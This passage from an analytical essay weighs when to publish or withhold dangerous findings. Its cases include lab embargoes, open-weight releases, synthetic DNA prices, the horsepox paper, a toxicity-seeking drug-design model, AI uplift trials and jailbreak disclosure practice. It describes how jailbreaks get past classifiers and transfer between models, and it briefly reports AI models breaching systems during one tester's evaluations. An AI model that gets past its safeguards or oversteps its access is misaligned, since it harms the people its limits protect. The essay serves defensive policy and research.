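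The embargo may also have weakened the lead it was supposed to protect. DeepMind accounted for 49% of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but its share fell to 18.6% by 2025–26, Nolan reported. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive. The timing fits, but current and former employees also mentioned lucrative offers, low morale and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. If even a few researchers left because of the embargo, they took unpublished ideas to the companies Google least wanted to have them.

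### Releasing last year's model

Some developers release a model's weights after replacing it with a better one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this with Grok 1 in 2024 and Grok 2 in August 2025. It had trained and used Grok 2 in 2024, according to the download page, xAI's *Grok 2*. The model was therefore out of date by then, and leading rivals could learn little from it.

Musk promised at the time to release Grok 3 openly in about six months (Alomar, 2025, *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*). That meant February 2026, a year after xAI unveiled the model. That month, someone on X asked whether Grok 3 would be made openly available, and Musk answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated this answer as fulfilling the promise, but Musk had only repeated it. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing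 Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, later described the promise as still unfulfilled after a year. As of December 2026, about ten months after the promised date, xAI still does not seem to have released the weights, even though its current model is Grok 4.7.

Protecting a lead is a weak explanation for this delay, since xAI has replaced Grok 3 several times. The company may have had another reason, or nobody may have got round to it. A researcher who had planned a project around the February date could not have held xAI to it.

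Even when xAI kept its word, it did not publish its training methods. The European Open Source AI Index, which records what developers disclose, lists final weights for Grok 2 but no training code, paper or weights for the base model, the version before the last stages of training. Outsiders can test how Grok 2 behaves but can't reproduce it. DeepMind's embargo has roughly the opposite result, since outsiders can eventually read about a method but don't get Gemini itself.

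xAI also tried to limit how much the release would help other developers. The licence forbids anyone to use Grok 2 to develop or train other large models, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* explains. This could let academics examine the model without giving the ten followers a shortcut. But Grok 2 may still be better than a follower's own model, and xAI would struggle to prove that a secretive developer had used it for distillation. A licence is also unlikely to deter someone who wants the model for a crime, and a model that is obsolete for xAI's purposes may be perfectly good for theirs.

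### Publishing the safety-relevant parts first

A laboratory can publish an insight in parts. Suppose its training recipe also makes models more likely to hide their mistakes. Other developers and the public need to know about this side effect, and the laboratory can describe it and explain how to test for it without revealing the recipe.

The saving can also matter for safety. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. If the recipe halves the computing needed, a developer could build an equally capable model that falls below the threshold. Regulators would need to know that this is possible, but they would not need the settings and data mixture that make it work.

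However, telling people that a method exists can help them find it. The news that GPT-3 existed may have saved Google and DeepMind six months. The laboratory might therefore tell regulators and outside evaluators in confidence before parity, and wait until month 6 to tell the public about the saving and the side effect. If this news saved each follower four months, the total saved would be 40 months, instead of the 90 from publishing the whole recipe. The laboratory could publish the rest once the followers no longer needed it.

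Companies may be reluctant to release the safety findings first because those findings are often embarrassing. DeepMind reportedly blocked some papers on vulnerabilities but only delayed others on commercially useful methods. Independent evaluators could publish safety findings instead, but companies' worries about trade secrets are an obstacle. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) describes these worries. An agreement could address them by letting the company remove details of how it trained the model and letting evaluators describe what the model did in their tests. The two sides would still have disputes, since describing how a model fails sometimes reveals how the company trained it. A third party could settle those disputes so that the company is not the only judge of what counts as a trade secret.

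## Why a misuse-enabling finding can become more dangerous

A misuse-enabling finding, unlike a training insight, can become more dangerous over the years as the other inputs to an attack, such as materials, equipment and skill, become cheaper or easier to find. An attacker needs all of these inputs, so the scarcest one matters most, and even free chemicals wouldn't help someone who lacks the skill to use them.

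An attacker needs all of these inputs, so the scarcest one matters most. Free chemicals are no use to someone who can't do chemistry.

### A million-dollar project

Suppose a harmful project needs a published finding plus $1 million of other inputs, and the price of those inputs halves every two years. Suppose also that ten groups willing to attempt the project can spend at least $1 million, and that each halving of the price doubles the number of willing groups that can afford the inputs. Then 20 groups could afford them after two years, when the price is $500,000, and 100 could once it falls to $100,000.

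| Year | Price of the other inputs | Willing groups that can afford them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | 10 |
| 2 | $500,000 | 20 |
| 4 | $250,000 | 40 |
| 6 | $125,000 | 80 |
| 8 | $62,500 | 160 |
| 10 | $31,250 | 320 |

After *t* years, 10 × 2^(t/2) groups can afford the project. If each is equally likely to carry it out in any given year, more than half of the ten-year risk falls in the last two years. A laboratory that kept the finding secret for five years and then published it would avoid only about 15% of that risk.

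Someone else may publish the finding first. If there is a 1% chance of that each month, the finding has a 30% chance of still being secret after ten years. Averaged over both outcomes, the laboratory's silence would then be holding back 96 groups, almost ten times as many as at the start. The number of groups grows by about 2.9% a month, so silence becomes more valuable over time as long as the monthly chance of publication is below 2.9%. If it were 10%, the rediscovery rate in the earlier example of a training insight, silence would lose more than half its value in the first year.

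The smooth doubling depends on the assumed budgets. If nearly all the willing groups had about $50,000, the number able to afford the project would barely change for eight years and then jump. Some inputs may also never get cheaper. If $50,000 of the original $1 million went to rent and wages that stayed the same, about 125 groups could afford the project in year 10 instead of 320.

### The price of synthetic DNA

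Researchers can order synthetic DNA made to a requested sequence, and its price is the best-known measure of how accessible biology is becoming. World Science Scholars' *The Synthetic Biology Revolution* reports that the price fell from $4 per base (one "letter" of DNA) in 2003 to $0.04 in 2015. The price therefore halved every 1.8 years, slightly faster than in the example.

Other figures suggest a much slower decline. According to *On DNA and Transistors*, GenScript, a large supplier, reported an average price of $0.34 per base pair for genes in 2014. The post questioned whether that figure counted both strands of the DNA. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026) found GenScript advertising $0.15 in August 2026, which implies that its price took about ten years to halve. If the inputs in the example became cheaper at that rate, 20 groups could afford them after a decade instead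 of 320.

The price of writing DNA may be falling faster again. Elegen's *ENFINIA DNA 2025 Pricing Update* listed DNA from $0.15 per base pair, and the manufacturer cut its lowest list price to $0.07 in January 2026. Still, writing DNA has become cheaper far more slowly than reading it. CFG's *Emerging biotech atlas part two* puts the cost of reading a human genome at €2.5 billion in 2003 and as little as €100 to €200 now.

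These prices are an imperfect guide even to the cost of making DNA. Companies have often sold it at a loss (synthesis.cc, 2022), so a price cut may mean only that investors are covering the difference. synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025) adds that short pieces made in tiny volumes supposedly cost between $0.00001 and $0.001 per base, but reliable data are hard to get.

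DNA prices are an even worse measure of danger. A skilled team with a good laboratory might have been able to do serious harm at 2015 prices, while an untrained person might fail even if the DNA were free.

### The horsepox dispute

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans on building the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, and nobody has detected it in the wild since the 1980s. But it is closely related to variola, the virus that causes smallpox, which vaccination wiped out. Only two laboratories, in Russia and the United States, are known to hold variola. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* reports that the horsepox project cost about $100,000 and took about six months. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) gives $100,000 as the cost of the DNA alone, so the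 figure probably leaves out the salaries of experienced virologists and the laboratory they already had.

Tonix, a biotech company, paid for the work because it hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz thought this benefit was weak, since newer vaccines already avoided the heart problems older ones sometimes caused, and the US government did not want to fund another. He also objected that the research was not subject to US oversight of dangerous experiments, which covered only institutions with federal funding. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that publication had made smallpox technically easier to create and that the benefits did not justify this.

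In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accepted that a method for building horsepox could also be used to build variola. They defended publication and argued that locking up the remaining samples could no longer keep the world safe from smallpox. Volker Thiel, the paper's academic editor, argued in *Synthetic viruses* that the work had not greatly changed the likelihood of smallpox returning.

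Much of the disagreement is about how much the paper added to what a competent virologist could already do. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a 2026 history, supports the critics. Scientists had considered synthetic viruses of this family infeasible, and the paper provided a procedure that many molecular biologists could follow.

The same history also provides the best argument for publishing. After the paper appeared, the US government and DNA companies began considering stronger screening of orders. It is unclear whether they needed to see the method first. Evans had told advisers to the World Health Organization about the danger in November 2016, and Tonix announced its synthetic virus in March 2017. Officials had more than a year's warning, and the public had ten months, before anyone could read the full procedure. Perhaps the controversy over the paper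 drew attention that the private warning had not.

But controversy also spreads dangerous ideas. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) complained that media coverage had spelled out the paper's implications for people who would never have read it. This is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and withholding only the procedure would not have prevented it.

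Most of the dispute was about how risky the procedure was in 2018, but it is still in print, and its readers can now buy DNA for less and get much better advice from AI. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) used the case to examine how hard it is to forecast the risks of a discovery. Few people at the time would have considered chatbots in such a forecast.

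### Forty thousand toxic candidates

Drug-discovery researchers reported in 2022 that they had changed an AI model that designs medicines so that it rewarded predicted toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules (MIT Technology Review, Japanese edition, 2026). They included known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic.

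The researchers never made or tested any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones remained a prediction. The experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-design model. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, explains that the researchers published the result as a warning and withheld operational detail.

Splitting the finding this way protected some parts better than others. Readers learned the central idea, which takes one sentence to explain, and anyone with a similar model and some skill could try it. An attacker would still have to choose among thousands of unproven candidates, obtain controlled chemicals, and make the substance without being killed in the process. A list of candidates adds little to the danger while those steps are hard, especially since chemical weapons already exist.

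The list could become more useful if automation makes the later steps easier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes ChemCrow and Coscientist, two GPT-4-based systems that planned chemical reactions and carried them out on robotic equipment. Such equipment is still scarce, and its owners can control who uses it. If it became commonplace, withholding the list would matter more than it did in 2022.

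### Can AI replace laboratory skill?

If one in twenty of the groups in the worked example had someone skilled enough to do the work, 16 of the 320 groups in year 10 could go ahead. If AI advice raised that share to one in four, 80 could. Much of the danger therefore depends on whether AI can replace *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people usually get from experience and struggle to write down.

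The largest public test of this found that novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices without it. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together modelled the construction of a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned about half of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

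AI may still have helped participants in the trial. Those with AI tended to get further through the tasks, and the researchers estimated that it made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find.

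A reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that bad advice caused many of the failures. It draws on the notebooks of participants who had AI, for a task that required them to choose materials and a method before starting at the bench. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Some of the people who got bad advice would have failed anyway, so a new trial is needed to find out how many novices succeed with those models.

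The benefit of AI is clearer for work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI outperformed novices who had only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. Chan and colleagues report that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and conclude that current AI helps more with digital work than with physical work. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more worrying, because the Institute's internal studies found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship for the one task they checked. The heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more determined.

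Novices can learn some of the skills without much AI help. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. If they are right, inexperience was always a weaker barrier to misuse than it seemed, so AI lowers that barrier by less than it would otherwise.

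AI may also make skilled people more dangerous. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to test and improve far more designs than before. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic blocked them, according to CBS News (2026, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). The cases don't prove that anyone was planning an attack, but they are a reason to study how AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

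### Defences and other limits

The overall danger may not grow, even as prices fall and AI advice improves. In the worked example, a defence that halved the expected harm from each attempt every two years would exactly cancel the growth in the number of groups. Many scientists think current measures against biological weapons are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition.

Vaccine defenses are unusually strong for smallpox. Koblentz reported in 2018 that the United States had a standing requirement for enough second-generation vaccine for 300 million people, plus enough of a safer third-generation vaccine for 66 million. Japan had 30 million doses. But most other countries with stockpiles relied mainly on older vaccines, and a smallpox stockpile would not protect against an unrelated disease.

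DNA companies can refuse suspicious orders, but Esvelt wrote in 2018 that screening did not cover most firms. He proposed an international system that could check almost all commercial orders while keeping their contents confidential. Progress has been slow. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) described a US bill introduced in 2026 as the first serious bipartisan attempt to make screening mandatory. Screening also has to keep up with AI. Many systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, but researchers disclosed in 2025 that AI can design very different sequences with the same function.

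Cheap DNA sequencing helps defenders detect and identify an unfamiliar pathogen, and the price of sequencing has fallen much faster than the price of making DNA. AI companies can also detect suspicious use of their models, as Anthropic has done. They can't do this when an open-weight model runs on someone else's computer, and the UK AI Security Institute put the best open models only four to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

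A finding can also become obsolete. Suppliers may stop making a product that a procedure depends on, or an easier procedure may replace it. In the second case, withholding the old procedure achieves less even though attacks have become easier. A laboratory that judges a finding by how dangerous the whole field has become could keep it secret for years after it is obsolete.

### Does withholding only postpone the harm?

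An embargo on a finding that becomes more dangerous over time can end at a bad moment. In the example, ten groups can use the finding if the laboratory publishes immediately, but 57 can if it waits five years. All 57 would get it at once, perhaps with no more protection in place than at the start. Early publication at least alerts defenders while few people can use the method, and other scientists don't have to wait five years to see the work.

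The usual reply is that defences may arrive during the delay. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know about or anticipate a capability and when malicious people can practically use it. If a complete defence arrives in year 6, a five-year embargo avoids about two thirds of the total danger, compared with 15% of the ten-year total if no defence arrives. Even without a defence, five years in which nobody uses the method benefit the people it would otherwise have killed in that time.

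Withholding a finding to allow time for a defence works only if someone uses that time to build one, and a warning may not be enough to make that happen. Neither Evans's warning in 2016 nor the publication of the method led the United States to require screening. A laboratory that expects a defence should therefore be able to name who is building it and what they still need. If it can't, the delay may just move publication to a year when the finding is more dangerous.

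### Signs of rising, flat and falling risk

The most useful indicator of rising risk is the availability of the scarcest input. For many findings in biology, that input is probably skill, so repeating the 2025 trial with current models would be more informative than another survey of DNA prices. If a third of novices with AI finished the core tasks, instead of one in twenty, withholding a procedure that novices could follow would become much more important. The risk would be greater still if they did so with an open-weight model. Other signs of rising risk include automated laboratories that take orders from strangers and sharp price cuts by several suppliers of the scarce input.

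A risk is probably flat if repeated trials show little change, the scarce input costs about the same as last year, and defences have not improved. A lack of measurements is weak evidence that a risk is flat. In early 2025 nobody had run a large public trial of AI help in the laboratory. Biology experts and skilled forecasters then overestimated how many participants would finish, both with and without AI.

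The risk falls if suppliers screen nearly all orders, or if health services have enough of an effective vaccine and can distribute it quickly. Withholding the finding also achieves less if someone else publishes it or a simpler method replaces it. A laboratory can check whether public AI models already produce the finding when asked the right question. If they do, withholding it protects very little, even if the finding has become more dangerous.

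## Attack and elicitation methods that matter more as models improve

A method of misusing an AI model becomes more dangerous as models improve, just as a procedure for making a toxin becomes more dangerous as equipment and expertise get cheaper. Besides the method, a misuser mainly needs a capable model, and developers release a better one every few months.

A *jailbreak* is a method that gets past a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests and *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check conversations and block harmful ones. A *universal jailbreak* works on a wide range of harmful requests. An *elicitation method* draws more ability out of an existing model, for example through better instructions or tools. Researchers who test models for safety find both jailbreaks and elicitation methods, and have to decide what to publish.

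### Why the harm grows

The expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly its success rate times the harm someone could do with the unlocked model. If better safeguards cut a jailbreak's success rate from 80% on one model to 20% on a later one, but someone could do ten times as much harm with the later model, the expected harm would still be about 2.5 times as high.

| Model | Success rate | Potential harm | Expected harm |
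|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Later | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |

Expected harm has risen 2.5 times, and the developer would have to get the success rate below 8% to bring it under its original level. The increase is larger if attackers can retry. With five independent attempts, an attacker succeeds at least once 67% of the time on the later model and almost always on the earlier one, so expected harm rises nearly sevenfold between the two models.

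Potential harm is hard to measure, but the abilities that safeguards restrict are clearly growing. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model's security work to reviewing and patching code after it developed software attacks in tests, including two that exploited previously unknown flaws. A jailbreak that lifted this limit would be far more useful to a criminal than one for a model that could barely write an attack.

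Jailbreaking used to make models noticeably worse at their work, which gave some protection. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models, using science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it had the most time to think. If harm is proportional to the ability that remains, these figures raise the increase in the example from 2.5 times to about 3.4 times. However, Haiku is a small, cheap model rather than an earlier version of Opus, and the questions were multiple choice. In a preliminary experiment with a longer practical task, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so jailbroken models may keep less of their ability on long practical tasks than on exam questions.

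Jailbreak success rates don't fall automatically as models improve. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the testing organisation FAR.AI, attributes better safeguards to effort and investment. The testers took about five hours to break one model's safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute found that experts needed 40 times as long to find a biological jailbreak for one model as for another released six months earlier, but it still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

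Attackers can also use other tools, so a jailbreak may add less than the table suggests. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that compares the unlocked model with the tools available on the day of the assessment. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

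Suppose, in the worked example, that freely available models can already cause 8 of the later model's 10 units of harm. The jailbreak then adds 20% of the remaining 2 units, or 0.4, which is half what it added at first. Its danger therefore depends on how far guarded models are ahead of unguarded ones. *Policy Pulse (2026)*, a newsletter on reporting software flaws, reports a US government evaluation that put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks.

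### Elicitation methods

Elicitation can also matter more for better models. Suppose a dangerous project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and someone finds a method that halves a model's chance of failing at each step.

| Success per step, before and after | Whole project, before | Whole project, after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 80% to 90% | 11% | 35% |
| 90% to 95% | 35% | 60% |

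The method adds about 10 percentage points for the weakest model and about 25 for the strongest. The gain eventually shrinks, because a nearly perfect model has few errors left to remove.

A developer can fix a jailbreak, but it would hardly want to stop an elicitation method from working, because customers pay for the better work the method produces. It can only try to block the dangerous uses. Some elicitation methods are also valuable trade secrets, though their competitive value falls over time, as it does for training insights.

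Keeping these methods secret has an unusual drawback, because people who don't know the best ones will underestimate what a model can do. Opus 4.6 scored well below Anthropic's published results in Zhu and colleagues' standard setup, so they tested it again with more thinking. They also tried ten ways of putting the questions, and none was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks. An evaluator who used only one of them could easily have judged the model safer than it was.

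Underestimating a model's capabilities is hardest to undo when its weights are open. A developer might test a model, conclude that it is too weak to help with a weapon, and post the weights. If someone publishes a much better elicitation method a year later, everyone with a copy of the model can use that method on it. If evaluators got new methods before the public did, they could at least retest models whose weights have not yet been released.

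Some elicitation methods become obsolete because developers build them into the next model. People once got better answers by telling a model to work through a problem in writing, and reasoning models now do that by default. Publishing this method today would help almost nobody, including people who want to misuse models.

### What makes a jailbreak last

A jailbreak stays useful if it works on later models, if developers can't fix it centrally, or if other people already have the affected model's weights.

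Evidence on how well jailbreaks transfer between models is limited. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small models from separate training runs the same safety training, then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on them. Among pairs of models trained on the same data, only 27% shared the same best attack template out of 91. But the most effective tenth of prompts for one model worked only about 7% less often on the other, so an attacker who reused them would have lost little effectiveness. None of the models had more than a billion parameters, and the experiment did not compare successive generations with very different abilities.

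A developer can fix a safeguard quickly when it runs the model on its own servers. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it because Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, trained a new classifier, and restored access on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. It adds that weaker models could find the same software flaws. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

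Some fixes only delay the problem. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that after a model was trained to refuse one kind of jailbreak, attackers could still succeed with longer prompts. In the same paper, checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the success rate from 61% to 2%.

Developers can't make any of these repairs to a copy someone has already downloaded, but they can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model before releasing it. AISI tested this approach on open-weight protein models and found it effective, though further training could sometimes undo it. People who know how to retrain an open-weight model may not need a jailbreak, so publishing one mostly helps those who can download a model but can't alter it.

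### When developers and researchers disclose

Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* called early on for developers to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Anthropic did this with a jailbreak it published in 2024, briefing other developers in confidence first. It said it published so that more researchers could help with a fix, and because the attack was so simple that others would probably find it soon. It also thought that current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, but that future ones might.

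By 2025 researchers were calling for a more standardised way to report flaws in AI systems. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) summarised proposals for standard reports, legal protection for people who look for flaws, and a way to relay reports to other companies in the supply chain. Of the 264 AI vendors in the study, 36% had no reporting channel, and existing policies seldom covered jailbreaks. That September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI welcomed public reporting programmes and recommended a clear scope and reports that others can reproduce. They left open how to handle attacks that transfer between companies' models and how public the programmes should be, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

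In August 2026, the large developers still had no common practice for jailbreak disclosure, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic accepted reports of jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical and similar weapons only from researchers who had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred publication without its consent even after it had fixed the jailbreak, so the embargo had no end date. But Anthropic let anyone report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without such an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains the difference.

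Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google said it did so because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, to the address SpaceXAI gives for such reports and got only an automated reply.

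Independent evaluators can set their own deadlines. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) generally gives the developer of a public system at most 60 days before Transluce publishes a serious security flaw, unless both sides agree to an extension. The policy also lets Transluce warn other developers whose systems may have the same flaw, and withhold dangerous details indefinitely, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch. For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the limit from 90 days to 30 or 45.

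Coordinating disclosure across several companies is harder. In late July 2026, Irregular, which tests AI models, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies then disclosed the shared issue separately, with Google last. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would notify all affected developers and governments at once, allow a limited time for repairs, and then help the researcher publish. CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988, already receives reports through FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026. FLARE-AI still depends on developers choosing to respond.

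### Publish while models are weak, or wait?

The usual argument for publishing early, which Anthropic made in 2024, is that it is safest to learn how an attack works and practise repairing it while models are weak. The argument for delay is that attackers can keep the method and try it on every later model.

Suppose, in the first example, that a researcher finds the jailbreak while only the earlier model exists, and there is a 25% chance that attackers will soon find it independently. The jailbreak will work 80% of the time on both models if developers never hear of it, but if they do, repairs will cut its success rate on the later model to 20%.

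| Researcher's choice | Calculation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tell nobody | 25% × (0.8 + 8) | 2.2 |
| Publish immediately | 0.8 + 2 | 2.8 |
| Tell only developers | 25% × (0.8 + 2) | 0.7 |

Publishing is slightly worse than silence here. It would be better if repairs got the later success rate below 14%, or if attackers had a 50% chance of finding the jailbreak themselves, because the expected harm from silence would then be 4.4. Anthropic's decision to publish a simple attack therefore looks reasonable, particularly as it had warned other developers first.

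Telling only developers is by far the best option, provided they act on the report. If they ignore it, the expected harm goes back up to 2.2. A credible threat to publish after 60 days may therefore be useful even to a researcher who would rather not publish.

The argument for early publication is also weaker than it was in 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Today's models may still be weak compared with next year's, but publishing attacks that work on them is no longer harmless.

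### Testing transfer between generations

Researchers could settle much of this by taking jailbreaks that worked on one generation of models and trying them on the next two or three, with each generation's own safeguards in place. They would need to test each jailbreak both unchanged and after a skilled person had spent, say, a day adapting it, because an exact prompt may stop working while the idea behind it remains useful. They would also need to measure how much of its ability the model kept when jailbroken.

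If adapted jailbreaks rarely worked on the next generation of models, early publication would do little harm beyond that done with the weak model. If most of them still worked, the case for delay would be much stronger. Comparing published jailbreaks with ones that developers learned about privately would show whether publication led to better repairs or whether developers would have made them anyway.

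Zhu and colleagues came fairly close to such a test. They tried jailbreaks on three Claude models with 25 harmful biology prompts. The strongest jailbreaks got 92% to 100% of the prompts past the classifier with little loss of model ability. Some complex ones also got through but reduced the model's performance by about a third, and the classifier almost always blocked most of the rest. However, the researchers used the latest classifier for all three models, so the results don't show whether a jailbreak still works after a developer replaces its safeguards. AISI's 40-fold increase doesn't show this either, because it measures how long experts take to find a new jailbreak, and an attacker whose old one still works doesn't need a new one.

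Developers are best able to run the full test because they have the old models, the successive classifiers and years of jailbreak reports. Outsiders who submitted those reports under non-disclosure agreements may not be allowed to say which of their jailbreaks still work.

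## Software flaws: embargoes that have been measured and shortened

People who find ordinary software flaws have worked to fixed disclosure deadlines for years, while researchers who find jailbreaks still have no common rules for publishing them. Software researchers have also measured how often two people find the same flaw, which few other fields have tried. Within three days of each other in November 2026, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced shorter deadlines. Both said AI had made it more likely that someone else would find the same flaws.

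### From report to repair

Most of these researchers practise *coordinated disclosure*. The researcher first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or open-source maintainers responsible for the software. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix without telling the public, then releases it as a patch, which users install. Finally, the researcher publishes the technical details. The researcher usually sets a deadline at the start and publishes when it passes, even if the vendor has done nothing, because some vendors would otherwise never fix the flaw.

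The main alternative is full disclosure, in which the researcher publishes all the details immediately. Many people worry that attackers would then exploit the flaw widely before anyone could fix it (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*). Security researchers still want the details to come out eventually, so that everyone affected knows about the flaw and other developers can avoid the same mistake.

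A flaw stops being dangerous to a user only when that user installs the patch. Until then, the patch can make things worse, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. The time between a patch's release and its installation is the *patch gap*. Suppose a million people use a program, and each week half of those who still lack the patch install it. If attackers need 30 days to work out the flaw from the patch, about 51,000 people will still be vulnerable by then, compared with about 906,000 if attackers need one day.

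### How often two people found the same flaw

The best-known measurements of rediscovery date from 2017, before AI models could find serious flaws on their own. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined more than 200 secret exploits, which are working attacks on particular flaws. They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. The average flaw stayed secret for almost seven years.

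Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and found that 15% to 20% were discovered independently by at least two people within a year.

The two samples were very different. The RAND exploits came from a private group that wanted to keep the flaws it found secret and probably preferred ones that were hard to find. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't count a rediscovery if the second finder also kept it secret. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, in popular programs that many researchers were searching at once, often for a reward.

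Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery, the RAND figure gives about a 1.5% chance that someone else would find and disclose a flaw during a 90-day embargo, and the figure from Herr and colleagues gives 4% to 5%. But the rate wasn't constant. For Android, rediscovery reached 20% within 90 days and only a little over 21% within 120, so most of the second finders turned up early, perhaps because they were looking at the same new code or using the same new tool. A vendor that took 90 days to fix a flaw in 2017 therefore ran a risk of between 1 in 70 and 1 in 5, depending on the software.

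### The deadlines of November 2026

Since 2021, Project Zero had followed a "90 + 30" rule. The vendor had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if it did, Project Zero waited 30 days after the patch before publishing so that users could install it. On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced this rule with "Full 90" (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, regardless of whether or when the vendor patches it. The limit drops to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

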